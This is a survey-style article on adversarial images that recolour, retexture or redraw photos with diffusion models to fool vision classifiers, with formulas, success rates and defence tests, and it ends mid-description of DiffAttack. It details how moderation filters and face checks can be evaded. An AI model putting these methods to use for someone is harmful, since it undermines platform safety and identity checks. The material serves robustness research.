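# Adversarial images that look like everyday edits, and the security of content moderation and face recognition

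## What a semantically robust adversarial image is

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has deliberately changed so that a computer vision system gets it wrong but people still see what it shows. The best-known examples contain noise too faint to see. Others have visible changes that few people would find odd, such as a colour filter, a retouched background or different make-up on a face. An adversarial image is semantically robust to the degree that it keeps its meaning for people and looks like an ordinary picture while still fooling the system. These images are a security concern because online platforms use vision systems to screen uploads for prohibited material, and phones and building entrances use them to check faces.

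### From pixels to a label

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, and each pixel holds three numbers, for red, green and blue, usually on a scale from 0 to 255. An image classifier takes these numbers as one list, which has 150,528 entries for a photo of 224 by 224 pixels. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the usual arrangement, in which the list passes through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of learned weights, adds further learned numbers and applies a simple non-linear function. The result is one raw score for each possible label. A function called softmax turns the scores into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, and the classifier's answer is the label with the highest number. If the numbers are 0.48 for "jacket", 0.41 for "dress" and 0.11 for "curtain", the answer is "jacket", but moving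 only 0.04 from "jacket" to "dress" would change it to "dress".

This procedure does not guarantee that the numbers that affect the scores are the ones that matter to a person. Carlini and Wagner made a well-known ImageNet classifier mislabel photographs by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a change no viewer could detect. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) defines an adversarial example broadly, as any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake, including one made from scratch. Most of the image literature is narrower and starts from an existing picture that the model classifies correctly.

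How an attacker finds the right change depends on their access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's internals and can calculate, for every number in the list, whether raising or lowering it would make the correct answer less likely. The simplest method then shifts every number slightly in that direction at once. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks the internals but can still submit images and watch the answers, or build a substitute model, attack that, and hope for transfer, which means that an image made to fool one model also fools another. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, advise anyone testing a defence to assume the white-box case, because a defence that survives a fully informed attacker should also survive a less informed one, but the reverse does not hold. But even full knowledge does not guarantee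 an easy attack. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, had complete access to deployed systems with millions of users and found that attackers who knew every component still seldom succeeded on the first attempt.

### The norm limit and a blue jacket

An attacker with no restrictions at all could simply swap a photo of a cat for a photo of a dog, which would prove nothing about the classifier. Researchers therefore usually cap the distance between the original image x and the changed image x′. With pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the general formula is

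‖x′ − x‖ₚ = ( Σᵢ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|ᵖ )^(1/p) ≤ ε

where i runs over every number in the list and ε is the cap. Setting p to 2 gives ordinary straight-line distance. The most popular version lets p go to infinity, which leaves only the largest single change:

‖x′ − x‖∞ = maxᵢ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε

Under this rule the attacker may alter every pixel, but may not change any of a pixel's three colour values by more than ε. An attack that obeys such a cap is called norm-bounded. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of defended models, uses an ε of 8/255 for the small images in the CIFAR test sets and 4/255 for the larger images in ImageNet. Researchers chose these limits so that every altered image within them should keep its true label.

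Suppose a red jacket in a photograph, with pixel value (200, 40, 40), is recoloured blue, (40, 40, 200). Red falls by 160, blue rises by 160 and green doesn't change, so the largest single change is 160/255, twenty times the limit of 8/255. If the jacket covers 100 pixels of a CIFAR image, the straight-line distance between the two versions is about 8.9, also far above RobustBench's limit of 0.5. Yet the photo still shows a jacket, and someone who never saw the red one has no reason to suspect an edit.

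Pixel distance and human perception can disagree in both directions. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that a slight rotation is almost invisible to people but very large in pixel terms, whereas removing a few important edges can alter what people see with only a small change in pixel terms. Carlini and Wagner conceded that no distance measure matches human perception perfectly, and they used the standard ones because earlier work had. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) reports a survey of 32 papers, of which 27, each with over 100 citations, used pixel norms. Half of the 27 did so because other papers did, a fifth assumed without evidence that the norms fit human perception, and the rest gave no justification. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) still describes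 the relationship between such norms and human perception as "not straightforward".

### A definition that rests on human judgement

Attacks that drop the pixel cap go by the name of unrestricted attacks, which is a little misleading. As *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) notes, these images must stay faithful to the meaning of the original, or the exercise loses its point. Something has to take the place of the cap, and the most exact proposal comes from Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, a framework for testing such images on human viewers. They begin with an image x that has exactly one correct label, which the model gets right. An edit whose size no pixel norm governs turns x into x′. The result is an unrestricted adversarial example if it meets three conditions:

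- People give x′ the same label as x. Formally, the label that human annotators most often choose is the same for both.
- The model gives x′ a different label from the one people give it.
- People's average rating of how modified x′ looks lies within a tolerance Δ of their average rating for original images: |E[R(x′)] − E[R(x)]| ≤ Δ.

The ratings run from −2, "definitely modified", to +2, "definitely real", and Fazlija and colleagues set Δ at 0.2. If viewers give the untouched photographs an average of 1.0, the altered ones must average between 0.8 and 1.2. Comparing altered images with the originals' score is more sensible than requiring a perfect +2, because people also suspect unaltered photographs. Many ImageNet photos are old, with low resolution and uneven lighting, so an altered image that has the same flaws fits in with its source even if it would look poor next to a modern photograph.

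Because the model must start out right, the attack success rate is the share of correctly labeled images whose verdict the change overturns. If a model labels 80 of 100 photos correctly and an attack overturns 40 of those, the success rate is 50%. Counting every wrong answer after the attack would give 60%, because it would include the 20 photos the model had already mislabeled. Studies of moderation filters instead measure the share of initially flagged images that the attack overturns, so percentages from the two kinds of study are not directly comparable.

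The rating condition is harder to apply than the other two. One can check the human label and the machine label on a single picture, but SCOOTER's statistical test compares averages over many pictures, so it evaluates an attack method rather than an individual image. A method could pass even if a few of its images looked obviously modified. The condition is also stricter than it may appear, because raters judge whether an image looks modified. A holiday photo with an obvious vintage filter would score badly, even though people post such pictures every day and nobody takes them for an attack.

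### Three demands, and who needs them

Papers on this subject often merge three requirements, though an image can meet some without meeting the others. Meaning preservation requires only that people give the changed image the same label as the original. Visual plausibility requires that the image, seen alone, could pass for an ordinary photo or an ordinarily edited one. Imperceptibility requires that people cannot tell that anyone changed the image. If the blue of the recoloured jacket spills onto the wearer's hands, the picture keeps its meaning but is no longer plausible. A vintage filter that tints the whole photo sepia leaves it plausible, but people can see the edit.

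Definitions differ in how strict they are. Hosseini and Poovendran, who introduced the term in *Semantic Adversarial Examples* (2018), allowed arbitrary changes as long as the image still represented the same object. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (2018) is similarly permissive and counts a stop sign in a new font and a smaller size if people still recognise it as a stop sign. Both definitions require little more than preserved meaning, while SCOOTER's also requires a form of imperceptibility. The same images can therefore be a successful attack under one definition and a failed attack under another.

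The right demand depends on what the attacker wants, and the work of Gilmer and colleagues is still the most useful guide to this. Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by what they may submit: a change that no one can distinguish from the original, any change that preserves the content of a given picture, any input that arouses no suspicion, any input that carries a certain content, or anything at all. *SoK* (2024), a survey, recasts this list in terms of an observer who must tell adversarial inputs from harmless ones in each situation.

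A spammer who sends adverts as images needs recipients to be able to read them. The images can look bizarre, and they need not be edits of existing images, since spammers often make them from scratch to get past the filter. Someone who wants to post a particular compromising photo has less freedom, because the person in it must stay recognisable, but they don't need to hide the edit either. Gilmer and colleagues also mention pirated broadcasts of boxing matches, whose viewers put up with strange cropping because they want to see the fight.

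How an impostor must look depends on whether a person is also watching. At an entrance with both a camera and a guard, the disguise must look like a real person with a mostly uncovered face. It only has to be plausible, because the guard has no "before" picture of the impostor to compare it with. But if the guard checks the visitor against the stored photo that the system has matched, the impostor must fool the guard as well, and Gilmer and colleagues think a good prosthetic mask would work better than specially patterned glasses. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone by face recognition has no human observer and can present anything that works.

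The laboratory attacker receives a random picture from a test set and may change it only within ε. These rules are meant to keep the change imperceptible when the picture is compared with the original. Gilmer and colleagues found them in well over fifty papers, but searched without success for a compelling example of a real product or service whose attackers would be bound by them. In many cases subtlety would help an attacker, for instance by providing deniability or delaying discovery, but the attacker could manage without it. A failed search is weaker evidence than a count of real incidents, and Gilmer and colleagues call their own scenarios sketches. Still, Evtimov and colleagues reached the same view after inspecting deployed systems, where they judged cruder attacks more likely and just as hard to stop.

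### "Semantic robustness" as a property of models

"Semantic robustness" has no settled definition and is not the agreed name for any of these demands. Many researchers apply the phrase to the model instead of the image. In *Towards Analyzing Semantic Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Hamdi and Ghanem (2019) use it to mean that a classifier keeps its answer when the scene changes in ways that people can name, such as the camera angle. In one of their tests, turning a teapot slightly cut a classifier's confidence from 100% to almost zero, although people in the laboratory recognised the teapot from every side. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against Semantic Perturbations* (2019) presents a way to verify that a model withstands colour shifts, lighting changes and rotation.

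More recently, Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026) even contrast "semantic" with "adversarial" in *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*. They use "semantic" for the variations that occur between real images, which they estimate from each image's 500 nearest neighbours, and "adversarial" for arbitrary disturbances with no meaning. The phrase is also used for text. In AWS's *Using prompt datasets and available evaluation dimensions in model evaluation jobs*, a guide to testing language models, it means how little a model's output changes when the input contains typing errors or stray spaces.

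A model that is semantically robust in Hamdi and Ghanem's sense resists meaningful changes, while a semantically robust adversarial image contains meaningful changes that the model fails to resist. Progress on either kind of robustness undermines the other, so it helps to check whether a paper is describing an image or a classifier.

### Judging an image without its original

The main argument against using indistinguishability as a test is that people in real settings see adversarial images in isolation, as Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) observe in *Adversarial Image Color Transformations in Explicit Color Filter Space*. A moderator looking at an upload has no original to compare it with, so the picture can arouse suspicion only if it looks wrong by itself, however large the change. An attacker can therefore make large changes safely as long as whole groups of pixels change together in ways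 that people find natural, as when all of a jacket's red turns to blue.

This seems right but incomplete, because viewers already know how some things should look. Fazlija and colleagues note that a background wall looks natural in many colours, whereas a person or the sky looks natural in only a few. A viewer doesn't need a reference photo to notice that a green face looks wrong. Without the original file, viewers still compare the image with what they know about how such things look, and this comparison is often less strict but not always lenient.

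Researchers still have good reasons to use limits they can calculate. Carlini and colleagues, who accept that pixel norms are "highly limited" as a picture of real threats, argue that experiments can refute claims about a defence only if those claims state a limit on the attacker. With a limit, researchers can define the worst result an attacker could achieve within it and try to estimate that result. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) adds that pixel norms are easy to evaluate and do not depend on the task, which makes them a natural starting point. Each of RobustBench's norm-based leaderboards uses the same ε for every model, and without that shared limit the models' scores would not be comparable. Although success within the limit gives little assurance of robustness beyond it, a model that fails within the limit will almost certainly fail against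 a less restricted attacker, who can always use the same attacks.

For image classifiers, a limit on the norm gave researchers a necessary, though not sufficient, condition for robustness and let them compare methods. Work on language models has no equivalent, and Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position*, an essay on the state of the field, that this has made it harder to say what counts as a valid attack or whether defences are improving. They judged that even the bounded image problem, which they called a "toy" problem, was still largely unsolved.

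Gilmer and colleagues reply, in effect, that the toy problem no longer serves its purpose. Its inventors hoped that solutions would carry over to other kinds of attack, but so far they seem not to have. The two camps are closer than this suggests. Ian Goodfellow, one of those inventors, co-wrote both the 2018 critique and the 2019 guidelines by Carlini and colleagues. A pixel limit is defensible as a measuring tool, but much harder to defend as a description of what a spammer or an impostor will do.

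A limit can also apply to something other than pixels. Zhao and colleagues cap the settings of a colour filter, much like the curves in photo-editing software, and let the pixels change as much as those settings allow. Researchers can still specify and vary the attacker's freedom, even though a red jacket can turn blue. But the cap cannot establish that the result looks ordinary, so researchers still have to ask people whether it does.

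## Laboratory attacks that change colour and texture

Between 2018 and 2022, researchers published a series of attacks that recolour or retexture a photograph instead of adding faint noise. They differ mainly in which edits they permit, because the search behind them has nearly the same form every time. Let T be an edit with adjustable settings θ, so that T_θ(x) is the photo x after editing. The attacker looks for

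max_θ L( f(T_θ(x)), y )  subject to  θ ∈ Θ

where f is the classifier, y is the correct label, L measures the classifier's error and Θ is the set of settings that count as natural. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Color Fool*, write the constraint simply as "x′ is natural". No program can check that directly, so every method has to replace it with a rule that one can calculate.

Several of the attacks measure error as the highest raw score among the wrong labels minus the raw score of the right one. For the photo that scored 0.48 for "jacket" and 0.41 for "dress", this difference is ln(0.41/0.48), or about −0.16. The attack succeeds once the difference rises above zero. A white-box attacker can calculate how to raise it, while a black-box attacker can try settings at random and keep the first that works.

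Norm-bounded attacks fit the same formula, with one setting for each of the photo's 150,528 numbers. Most colour attacks have far fewer settings, and each setting changes many pixels together. This gives the attacker less freedom but makes the result more coherent.

### One shift for every pixel

The hue-shift attack, from *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, has only two settings. It describes each pixel by its hue (a position on the colour wheel, from 0 to 1), its saturation (how colourful it is) and its value (the largest of its red, green and blue numbers). It then changes the whole picture by the same amounts:

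H′ = (H + δ_H) mod 1,  S′ = clip(S + δ_S, 0, 1),  V′ = V

Hosseini and Poovendran left the value (brightness) unchanged because it carries most of an object's shape, and people name things by shape more than by colour. The program tries up to 1,000 random pairs of hue and saturation shifts and stops at the first that changes the label. The hue shift can be any size from the start, but the limit on the saturation shift starts at zero and rises with each trial, so the picture becomes garish or grey only if milder edits have failed. The attacker needs to see only the labels the classifier returns.

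The red jacket from the previous section, with pixel value (200, 40, 40), has a hue of 0. Adding two thirds to the hue gives (40, 40, 200), the pixel value of the blue jacket. But the wearer's face gets the same shift, and nothing in the rule prevents a skin tone of (220, 170, 140) from becoming (170, 140, 220), which is lilac.

On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, the attack cut the accuracy of a standard classifier, VGG16, from 93.6% to 5.7%. For more than 14% of the images, a single random hue was enough to cause an error. Another model had been trained to resist small pixel changes through adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data, but its accuracy still fell from 87.3% to 8.4%. Training VGG16 on randomly colour-shifted images raised its accuracy under attack to 69.1%, though Hosseini and Poovendran expected it to remain vulnerable to other kinds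 of meaningful change.

In two settings, the attacker has little control over which wrong label the classifier gives. Hosseini and Poovendran forced a chosen label in 35.4% of cases on CIFAR-10. Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, did so in 1.2% of cases on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

### Learned colours and borrowed textures

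Bhattad and colleagues designed a recolouring attack, cAdv, to make a photo look natural but get a label the attacker has chosen. It uses an existing neural network trained to colour black-and-white photos. The network takes the photo's lightness and a few "hints", which are spots where the user specifies the colour, and fills in the rest. The attack removes the photo's colour, then adjusts the colours and positions of the hints until the recoloured version gets the target label. Because the network has learned which colours usually go together and where objects end, most of its colouring is smooth and follows the outlines of objects.

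The first hints come from the original photo. To place them, the program divides the picture into eight clusters by colour and uses the network's uncertainty to find the clusters whose colour is least ambiguous. A road, for example, is less ambiguous than an umbrella, because roads are nearly always grey and umbrellas can be any colour. Taking 50 hints from the least ambiguous clusters keeps those areas near their true colours and lets the attack change the others. In the jacket photo, this should preserve the colour of the face better than that of the jacket.

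Bhattad and colleagues also tried altering the colouring network itself, which gave unrealistic pictures. To make the classifier label a car as a tench, a kind of fish, the attack made the grey road blue. To get the label "golf cart", it tinted the whole scene green. The classifier had apparently learned to associate fish with water and golf carts with grass.

Their texture attack, tAdv, starts with a picture of the target class that resembles the victim photo as closely as possible. A second network measures which visual features tend to occur together in each picture, a standard way to describe texture. The attack then changes the victim photo to reduce

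α × (difference in texture) + β × (classifier's error with respect to the target label)

with α at 250 and β at only 0.001, so most of the pressure comes from the texture. Left to run, the process would turn the photo into a stylised painting. Bhattad and colleagues therefore stopped it after 14 small steps, or after at most three rounds of 14.

With white-box access to ResNet50, DenseNet121 and VGG19, all common classifiers of the time, both attacks forced the chosen label on 98% to 100% of the photos. These were ImageNet photos from ten classes that the classifiers had first labelled correctly. The attacks transferred much less well to other classifiers. Of the cAdv images made on ResNet50, 29% fooled DenseNet121 and 31% fooled VGG19, compared with 17% and 11% for Carlini and Wagner's norm-based attack. Both attacks could also change one chosen word of a captioning model's output to "dog"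 and leave the rest intact.

In the defence tests, 38% to 52% of cAdv images and 31% to 36% of tAdv images still fooled ResNet50 after JPEG compression, compared with 11.5% for Carlini and Wagner's attack. Bhattad and colleagues found a less consistent advantage against feature squeezing, which reduces the number of colour levels or smooths neighbouring pixels together. After the mildest smoothing, 32% to 36% of successful cAdv images still worked, about the same as the 34% for an ordinary noise attack, while 51% to 59% of successful tAdv images did.

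An adversarially trained ResNet152 stopped all but 10% to 19% of cAdv's images and 2% to 7% of tAdv's. But the attacker had made the images on a different model, and an ordinary ResNet152 resisted cAdv about as well, so the adversarial training clearly helped only against tAdv.

### Different rules for walls and faces

*ColorFool*, by Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro, restricts colour changes in sensitive regions of the image. A segmentation model first labels each pixel as wall, tree, person and so on. People keep their original colours, vegetation may vary only among greens and yellows, and sky and water may vary only among greens and blues. Everything else may take any colour. The program draws random colour offsets within these limits, small at first and then larger, and leaves lightness unchanged. Like the hue shift, it needs only the classifier's output.

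A segmentation model will usually count clothes as part of the person, so the jacket would probably stay red while the wall behind it turned green. Recolouring the background can be enough to change the image's label. In one example from the paper, the label changed from "suit" to "racket" although the colours of the person in the suit stayed the same.

The attack changed the top label of ResNet50 on 91.7% of 3,000 ImageNet photos, 97.5% of CIFAR-10 test images and 95.9% of photos from 60 kinds of scene that a privacy competition had classed as sensitive. These percentages count all images, including those the classifier had mislabelled before the attack. Of the adversarial ImageNet images made using ResNet50, 34.8% also fooled ResNet18 and 59.2% fooled AlexNet, an older and weaker classifier. Only 11.4% of those made using AlexNet fooled ResNet50.

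ColorFool's reliance on a short list made by its inventors struck Yuan and colleagues as arbitrary, and they turned to the colours of real scenes instead. Their method, Natural Color Fool, draws on a library of 20 typical colour distributions for each of 150 kinds of thing, taken from a collection of labelled photographs. For each kind of thing in the victim photo, it picks one distribution at random, and it blends these into a single target palette according to how much of the picture each thing covers. It then recolours every pixel x by

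x′ = T(x − μ) + μ′

where μ and μ′ are the average colours of the photo and the target palette, and T is a 3 × 3 matrix that makes the spread of colours match as well. The program tries 50 palettes on a substitute model and keeps the most damaging one. It adjusts the nine entries of T by up to 0.2 each to increase the error further, repeats the whole procedure ten times and keeps the best result.

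The formula applies a single T to the whole picture, so the sky may not end up with the colours of a sky, even though the library's colours come from real skies and walls. Fazlija and colleagues later found strong colouring across entire images, and their human raters judged this method's pictures the most obviously modified of the six attacks tested.

### Curves and standard photo filters

The colour filter of Zhao and colleagues is a curve that sets how bright each level of red, green or blue becomes. It splits the range from 0 to 1 into K equal pieces and gives each piece a setting θ. A colour value v in the k-th piece becomes

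F(v) = [ θ₁ + … + θ_(k−1) + (K·v − (k − 1))·θ_k ] / (θ₁ + … + θ_K)

If all the settings equal 1/K, the curve is a straight line and nothing changes. Suppose K is 4 and the attack doubles the last setting for red, from 0.25 to 0.5. The jacket's red value of 200 then drops to 167, and a red value of 40 elsewhere in the photo drops to 32. Pixels with the same red value all change by the same amount, so an evenly coloured jacket stays evenly coloured. Zhao and colleagues mostly used 64 pieces and let each setting range from 1/64 to 16/64, so no piece could be more than 16 times as steep as another.

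They calculated the best direction to adjust each setting, which worked far better than searching at random within the same limits, even when the random search had ten times as many tries. On 1,000 ImageNet-style photos, the calculated attack fooled its white-box target, Inception-v3, 88.7% of the time. The same altered images fooled AlexNet 62.1% of the time and three stronger models 30% to 36% of the time.

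Ordinary filters reduce accuracy much less than optimised ones. In another test, Zhao and colleagues applied two popular Instagram styles, Nashville and Toaster, and the classifier's accuracy fell only from 95.1% to 86.2% and 87.8%. When they optimised the curve to imitate the same styles and also fool the classifier, accuracy dropped below 9%, though the pictures looked like ordinary filtered photos.

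Shamsabadi, Oh and Cavallaro, in *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters*, found a similar contrast with standard image-processing filters. Their method, FilterFool, trains a small network to imitate a given filter while deviating slightly to fool the classifier. They used it to imitate gamma correction and a logarithmic filter, which both alter brightness, and two kinds of detail enhancement. A plain logarithmic filter fooled ResNet50 on 6% of images and a plain nonlinear detail enhancer on 29%, whereas FilterFool's imitations of either fooled it on all of them. Strong plain filters could also fool a classifier often without any optimisation, on up to 51% of images for one setting of detail enhancement.

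FilterFool's transfer rate from ResNet50 to ResNet18 was 40.7% with nonlinear detail enhancement and 16.8% with the logarithmic filter, which is a subtler edit.

### Comparing the colour attacks on the same photos

The success rates above come from different photos, models and ways of counting, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Yuan and colleagues tested most of the colour attacks on the same 1,000 photos. The table gives the percentage of images made using ResNet-18 that other models misclassified. DeiT-S is a vision transformer, a newer type of classifier that processes a picture as a sequence of patches.

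| Images | ResNet-18 (white-box) | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photos | 16.1 | 11.4 | 7.5 | 5.8 |
| Hue shift | 93.4 | 46.9 | 37.0 | 22.2 |
| cAdv | 100.0 | 40.8 | 41.2 | 30.4 |
| ColorFool | 93.0 | 27.8 | 22.9 | 9.2 |
| Colour filter (2020 version) | 99.4 | 26.0 | 18.3 | 9.1 |
| Natural Color Fool | 92.9 | 72.1 | 66.7 | 32.8 |

Because these rates include photos that the models already mislabelled, ColorFool's 9.2% on DeiT-S is only 3.4 points above the rate for unaltered photos. Natural Color Fool transferred best by a wide margin. The crude hue shift beat ColorFool on every unfamiliar model in the table. Shamsabadi and colleagues found the same in their own ColorFool tests, and explained that the hue shift can recolour everything, including the regions that matter most to the classifier and those where people would notice. In this group of attacks, more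 natural-looking changes seem to transfer less well.

### Why smooth changes survive cleaning

Many defences assume that an attack consists of fine noise, and they clean an image before the classifier receives it. Suppose every pixel in a row of the red jacket should have a red value of 200, and noise has changed the row to 200, 208, 200, 193, 200. A median filter can replace each value with the middle value among itself and its two neighbours, which returns the altered values to 200. If the attacker has instead lowered the whole row to 40, the median is 40 everywhere and the filter changes nothing.

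The same goes for other kinds of cleaning. Reducing 256 colour levels to 16 puts the levels 17 apart, so a change of 8 disappears about half the time, but a change of 160 still moves the colour by nine or ten of those 16 levels. JPEG describes each small block of the image as an average colour plus patterns of increasing fineness, and it stores the finest patterns least precisely. Noise depends heavily on those fine patterns, whereas recolouring a wall mostly changes the averages.

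In the FilterFool study, Shamsabadi and colleagues tested how well attacks on ResNet50 survived attempts to clean the images. Heavy JPEG compression reduced the success rate of a standard noise attack from 100% to 38%, but that of the hue shift only from 89% to 68% and ColorFool's from 92% to 66%. FilterFool's fell to between 36% and 51%, depending on the filter, so not every edit that resembles a photo filter withstands compression as well. Some of the remaining success is due to damage from the cleaning. When the images were reduced to one bit per colour channel, the classifier got 93% to 96% of them wrong whichever attack had made them, presumably because so little of the picture was left.

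A fair test therefore puts unaltered photos through the same cleaning, as Yuan and colleagues did. The attacker used Inception-v3 to make the adversarial images in the next table. The first three columns give VGG-19's error rate without cleaning, after JPEG compression and after conversion to greyscale. The last column gives the error rate of a ResNeXt model with adversarial training and built-in noise removal.

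| Images | No cleaning | JPEG | Greyscale | Defended ResNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photos | 11.4 | 17.4 | 26.7 | 19.8 |
| Hue shift | 45.8 | 52.7 | 33.6 | 50.1 |
| cAdv | 23.4 | 30.6 | 27.8 | 33.1 |
| ColorFool | 31.8 | 42.1 | 31.1 | 46.3 |
| Colour filter (2020 version) | 24.1 | 31.2 | 30.8 | 29.3 |
| Natural Color Fool | 57.7 | 62.6 | 37.9 | 60.1 |

JPEG compression failed to help against Yuan and colleagues' attack, and the error rose in every row of the table. It rose by 5 points on their adversarial images but by 6 on unaltered photos, so this result doesn't support their conclusion that such defences can even boost the attack.

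Greyscale conversion did help against the colour attacks, bringing cAdv to within about one point of unaltered photos. The hue shift kept more of its effect, probably because it also changes the greyscale image. Recolouring the jacket preserves its "value" of 200, but the usual greyscale formula weights red more heavily than blue, so the red jacket comes out at 88 and the blue one at 58. cAdv holds fixed a measure of lightness closer to human vision, so little of its change remains once the colour is removed. Zhao and colleagues also found colour attacks more vulnerable to greyscale than to JPEG or median filtering. However, greyscale more than doubled VGG-19's errors on photos that had not been attacked.

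Adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of change the model was trained on. Zhao and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 model on noise and another on their colour filter. The noise-trained model was 49.6% accurate under the noise attack but only 16.5% accurate under the filter. The filter-trained model was 54.0% accurate under the filter but only 5.5% accurate under noise, lower than the 7.8% of a model with no adversarial training. ColorFool was even more successful against a noise-trained CIFAR-10 model, fooling it on 99.9% of images although its training included a further defence.

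### Retests in 2025

In 2025, Fazlija and colleagues tested three of the older attacks on a harder target, a ResNet-50 that ranked as the most resistant to norm-bounded attacks among models of that design on the RobustBench leaderboard. They used 2,966 ImageNet photos that the model classified correctly. The hue shift now succeeded on 14.2% of them and cAdv on 30.8%, but Natural Color Fool still reached 92.2%. cAdv's success rate fell steeply from the near-perfect scores in its original paper, even though any wrong label now counted as a success.

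Adversarial training is unlikely to explain all of the drop. The hue shift had defeated an adversarially trained model in 2018, though on much smaller pictures. Fazlija and colleagues also picked photos of single objects that the model labelled with high confidence, so an attack had to shift the model's output further to change the label. Either way, the early success rates depended a good deal on which models and photos the researchers chose, and the claim that unrestricted attacks bypass adversarial training is too strong for the two older methods.

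This ResNet-50 is an old design, and work on newer types of model has moved to related edits. *When Lighting Deceives* (2025) optimises the lighting of a scene to mislead vision-language models, which connect pictures with text. It tests several versions of CLIP, a widely used model of this kind, as well as captioning and question answering on everyday photos. It compares its attack with random lighting and two earlier lighting attacks but not with the recolouring methods, so it cannot update their success rates. The figures from 2018 to 2022 describe the classifiers of those years and are not estimates for a system in use in 2026.

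### From ImageNet to a working service

Even at the time, fooling an ImageNet classifier may have been weak evidence that a deployed service could be fooled. An ImageNet classifier assigns one of 1,000 labels, 130 of which are dog breeds. A moderation service makes much coarser distinctions, such as whether a picture contains nudity, so confusing a collie with a sheepdog would not affect its decisions.

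The FilterFool study supports this. Shamsabadi and colleagues sorted the 1,000 labels into 11 broad groups, such as dogs, birds and vehicles, and counted how often an attack moved the answer to a different group. By this measure, ColorFool's success rate on ResNet50 fell from 91.7% to 40.0%, and the hue shift's from 89.0% to 40.6%. Of 390 dog photos altered by ColorFool, 317 were classified as another breed of dog. After ColorFool, the correct label came first for only 16% of the images but was among the first five for 87%, close to the 91% for unaltered photos. A service that flags a picture whenever the score for a prohibited category passes a threshold might well have caught many of these images.

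But the attackers had not been trying to leave the group. FilterFool penalises every label in the original group, and with white-box access it moved the answer to a different group on practically every image. So broad categories alone offer no protection, although they make transfer harder. At best, 22% of the FilterFool images made on ResNet50 moved ResNet18's answer to a different group, and 29% moved AlexNet's. These figures are more relevant to someone attacking a service from outside, and they are still high enough to matter if the attacker can try several versions of a picture.

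The success of these attacks also depends on the task. Zhao and colleagues found scene classifiers easier to fool than ImageNet classifiers, perhaps because different scenes share many of the same objects and the models' predictions are less confident. They also attacked a model that rates photos as high or low in aesthetic quality. The optimised filters succeeded on only 26% and 39% of the images, while ordinary pixel noise succeeded on all of them. The model had probably learned to handle colour changes because people's ratings of photos depend on them. A moderation model trained on heavily filtered uploads could similarly resist recolouring, and ImageNet scores would not show this.

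## Laboratory attacks that use generative image editors

A classifier that has learned to ignore colour may still misclassify a photo whose texture, lighting or background has changed. Recolouring attacks can't make such changes, but a diffusion model can, because it redraws the picture instead of shifting its existing colours. Since 2023, researchers have built many attacks that use diffusion models, often Stable Diffusion, an open-source image generator.

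### How a diffusion model edits a photo

To train a diffusion model, developers add random noise to a huge number of pictures and have a neural network predict the noise. Subtracting the predicted noise gives something close to the original picture. To generate a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and repeats the subtraction in small steps, often 20 to 50.

Editing an existing photo usually begins with an encoder, which compresses it into a shorter list of numbers. One of the attacks below turns a photo of 256 by 256 pixels, with 196,608 colour values, into a code of 4,096 numbers. The program then mixes noise into the code:

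z_t = √ᾱ_t · z₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

Here z₀ is the code, ε is random noise and ᾱ_t falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as the noise level t rises. If ᾱ_t is 0.64, the mixture is 0.8 times the code plus 0.6 times the noise. After this noisy code is altered, the network removes the noise step by step and a decoder turns the result back into pixels. An editor that must stay close to the original photo can use inversion instead of random noise, running the noise-removal steps backwards to find a noisy code from which the network would redraw nearly the same photo.

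The noise level determines how much can change. With little noise, the layout and most details survive, whereas a lot of noise leaves the network free to invent. Solving the formula for z₀ also gives a quick preview of the finished picture:

ẑ₀ = (z_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε̂) / √ᾱ_t

where ε̂ is the network's guess at the noise. Suppose one number in the code is 0.5 and the noise added to it is 1.0, so the noisy value is 1.0. If the network guesses 0.9 for the noise, the preview gives 0.575, which is close to the original but not identical.

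An ordinary editor steers the redrawing with a written prompt, and an attacker also steers it towards images that a classifier gets wrong. In the search formula from the previous section, the settings θ can be the noisy code itself, the individual drawing steps, the strength of an instruction or the choice of random noise. The diffusion model replaces the hand-made rules about which colours look natural.

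### Altering the noisy code

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack*, introduced an early version called DiffAttack. They invert the photo, redraw it, measure how wrong a substitute classifier is about the result, and adjust the noisy code to increase the error. They also tried altering the text prompt, as many image editors do, but those attacks transferred poorly to other classifiers. The code changes so as to minimise

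α · L_attack + β · L_transfer + γ · L_structure

L_attack is the negative of the classifier's error. The other two terms use attention maps, which record how strongly the network links parts of the picture to words in a caption, or to other parts, as it generates the image.

L_transfer is the variance of the map between the caption and the pixels. Suppose the jacket photo has four regions, and the map assigns 70% of the weight for "jacket" to one region and 10% to each of the others. Reducing the variance pushes all four towards 25%, until the diffusion model no longer connects the word with the garment. Chen and colleagues reasoned that a picture that disrupts such a broadly trained model should also cause errors in unfamiliar classifiers. L_structure preserves the layout by penalising differences between the altered and unaltered pictures in how their parts relate to each other. Because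 the early drawing steps settle the layout, Chen and colleagues also limited the inversion to the later steps, which settle the detail.

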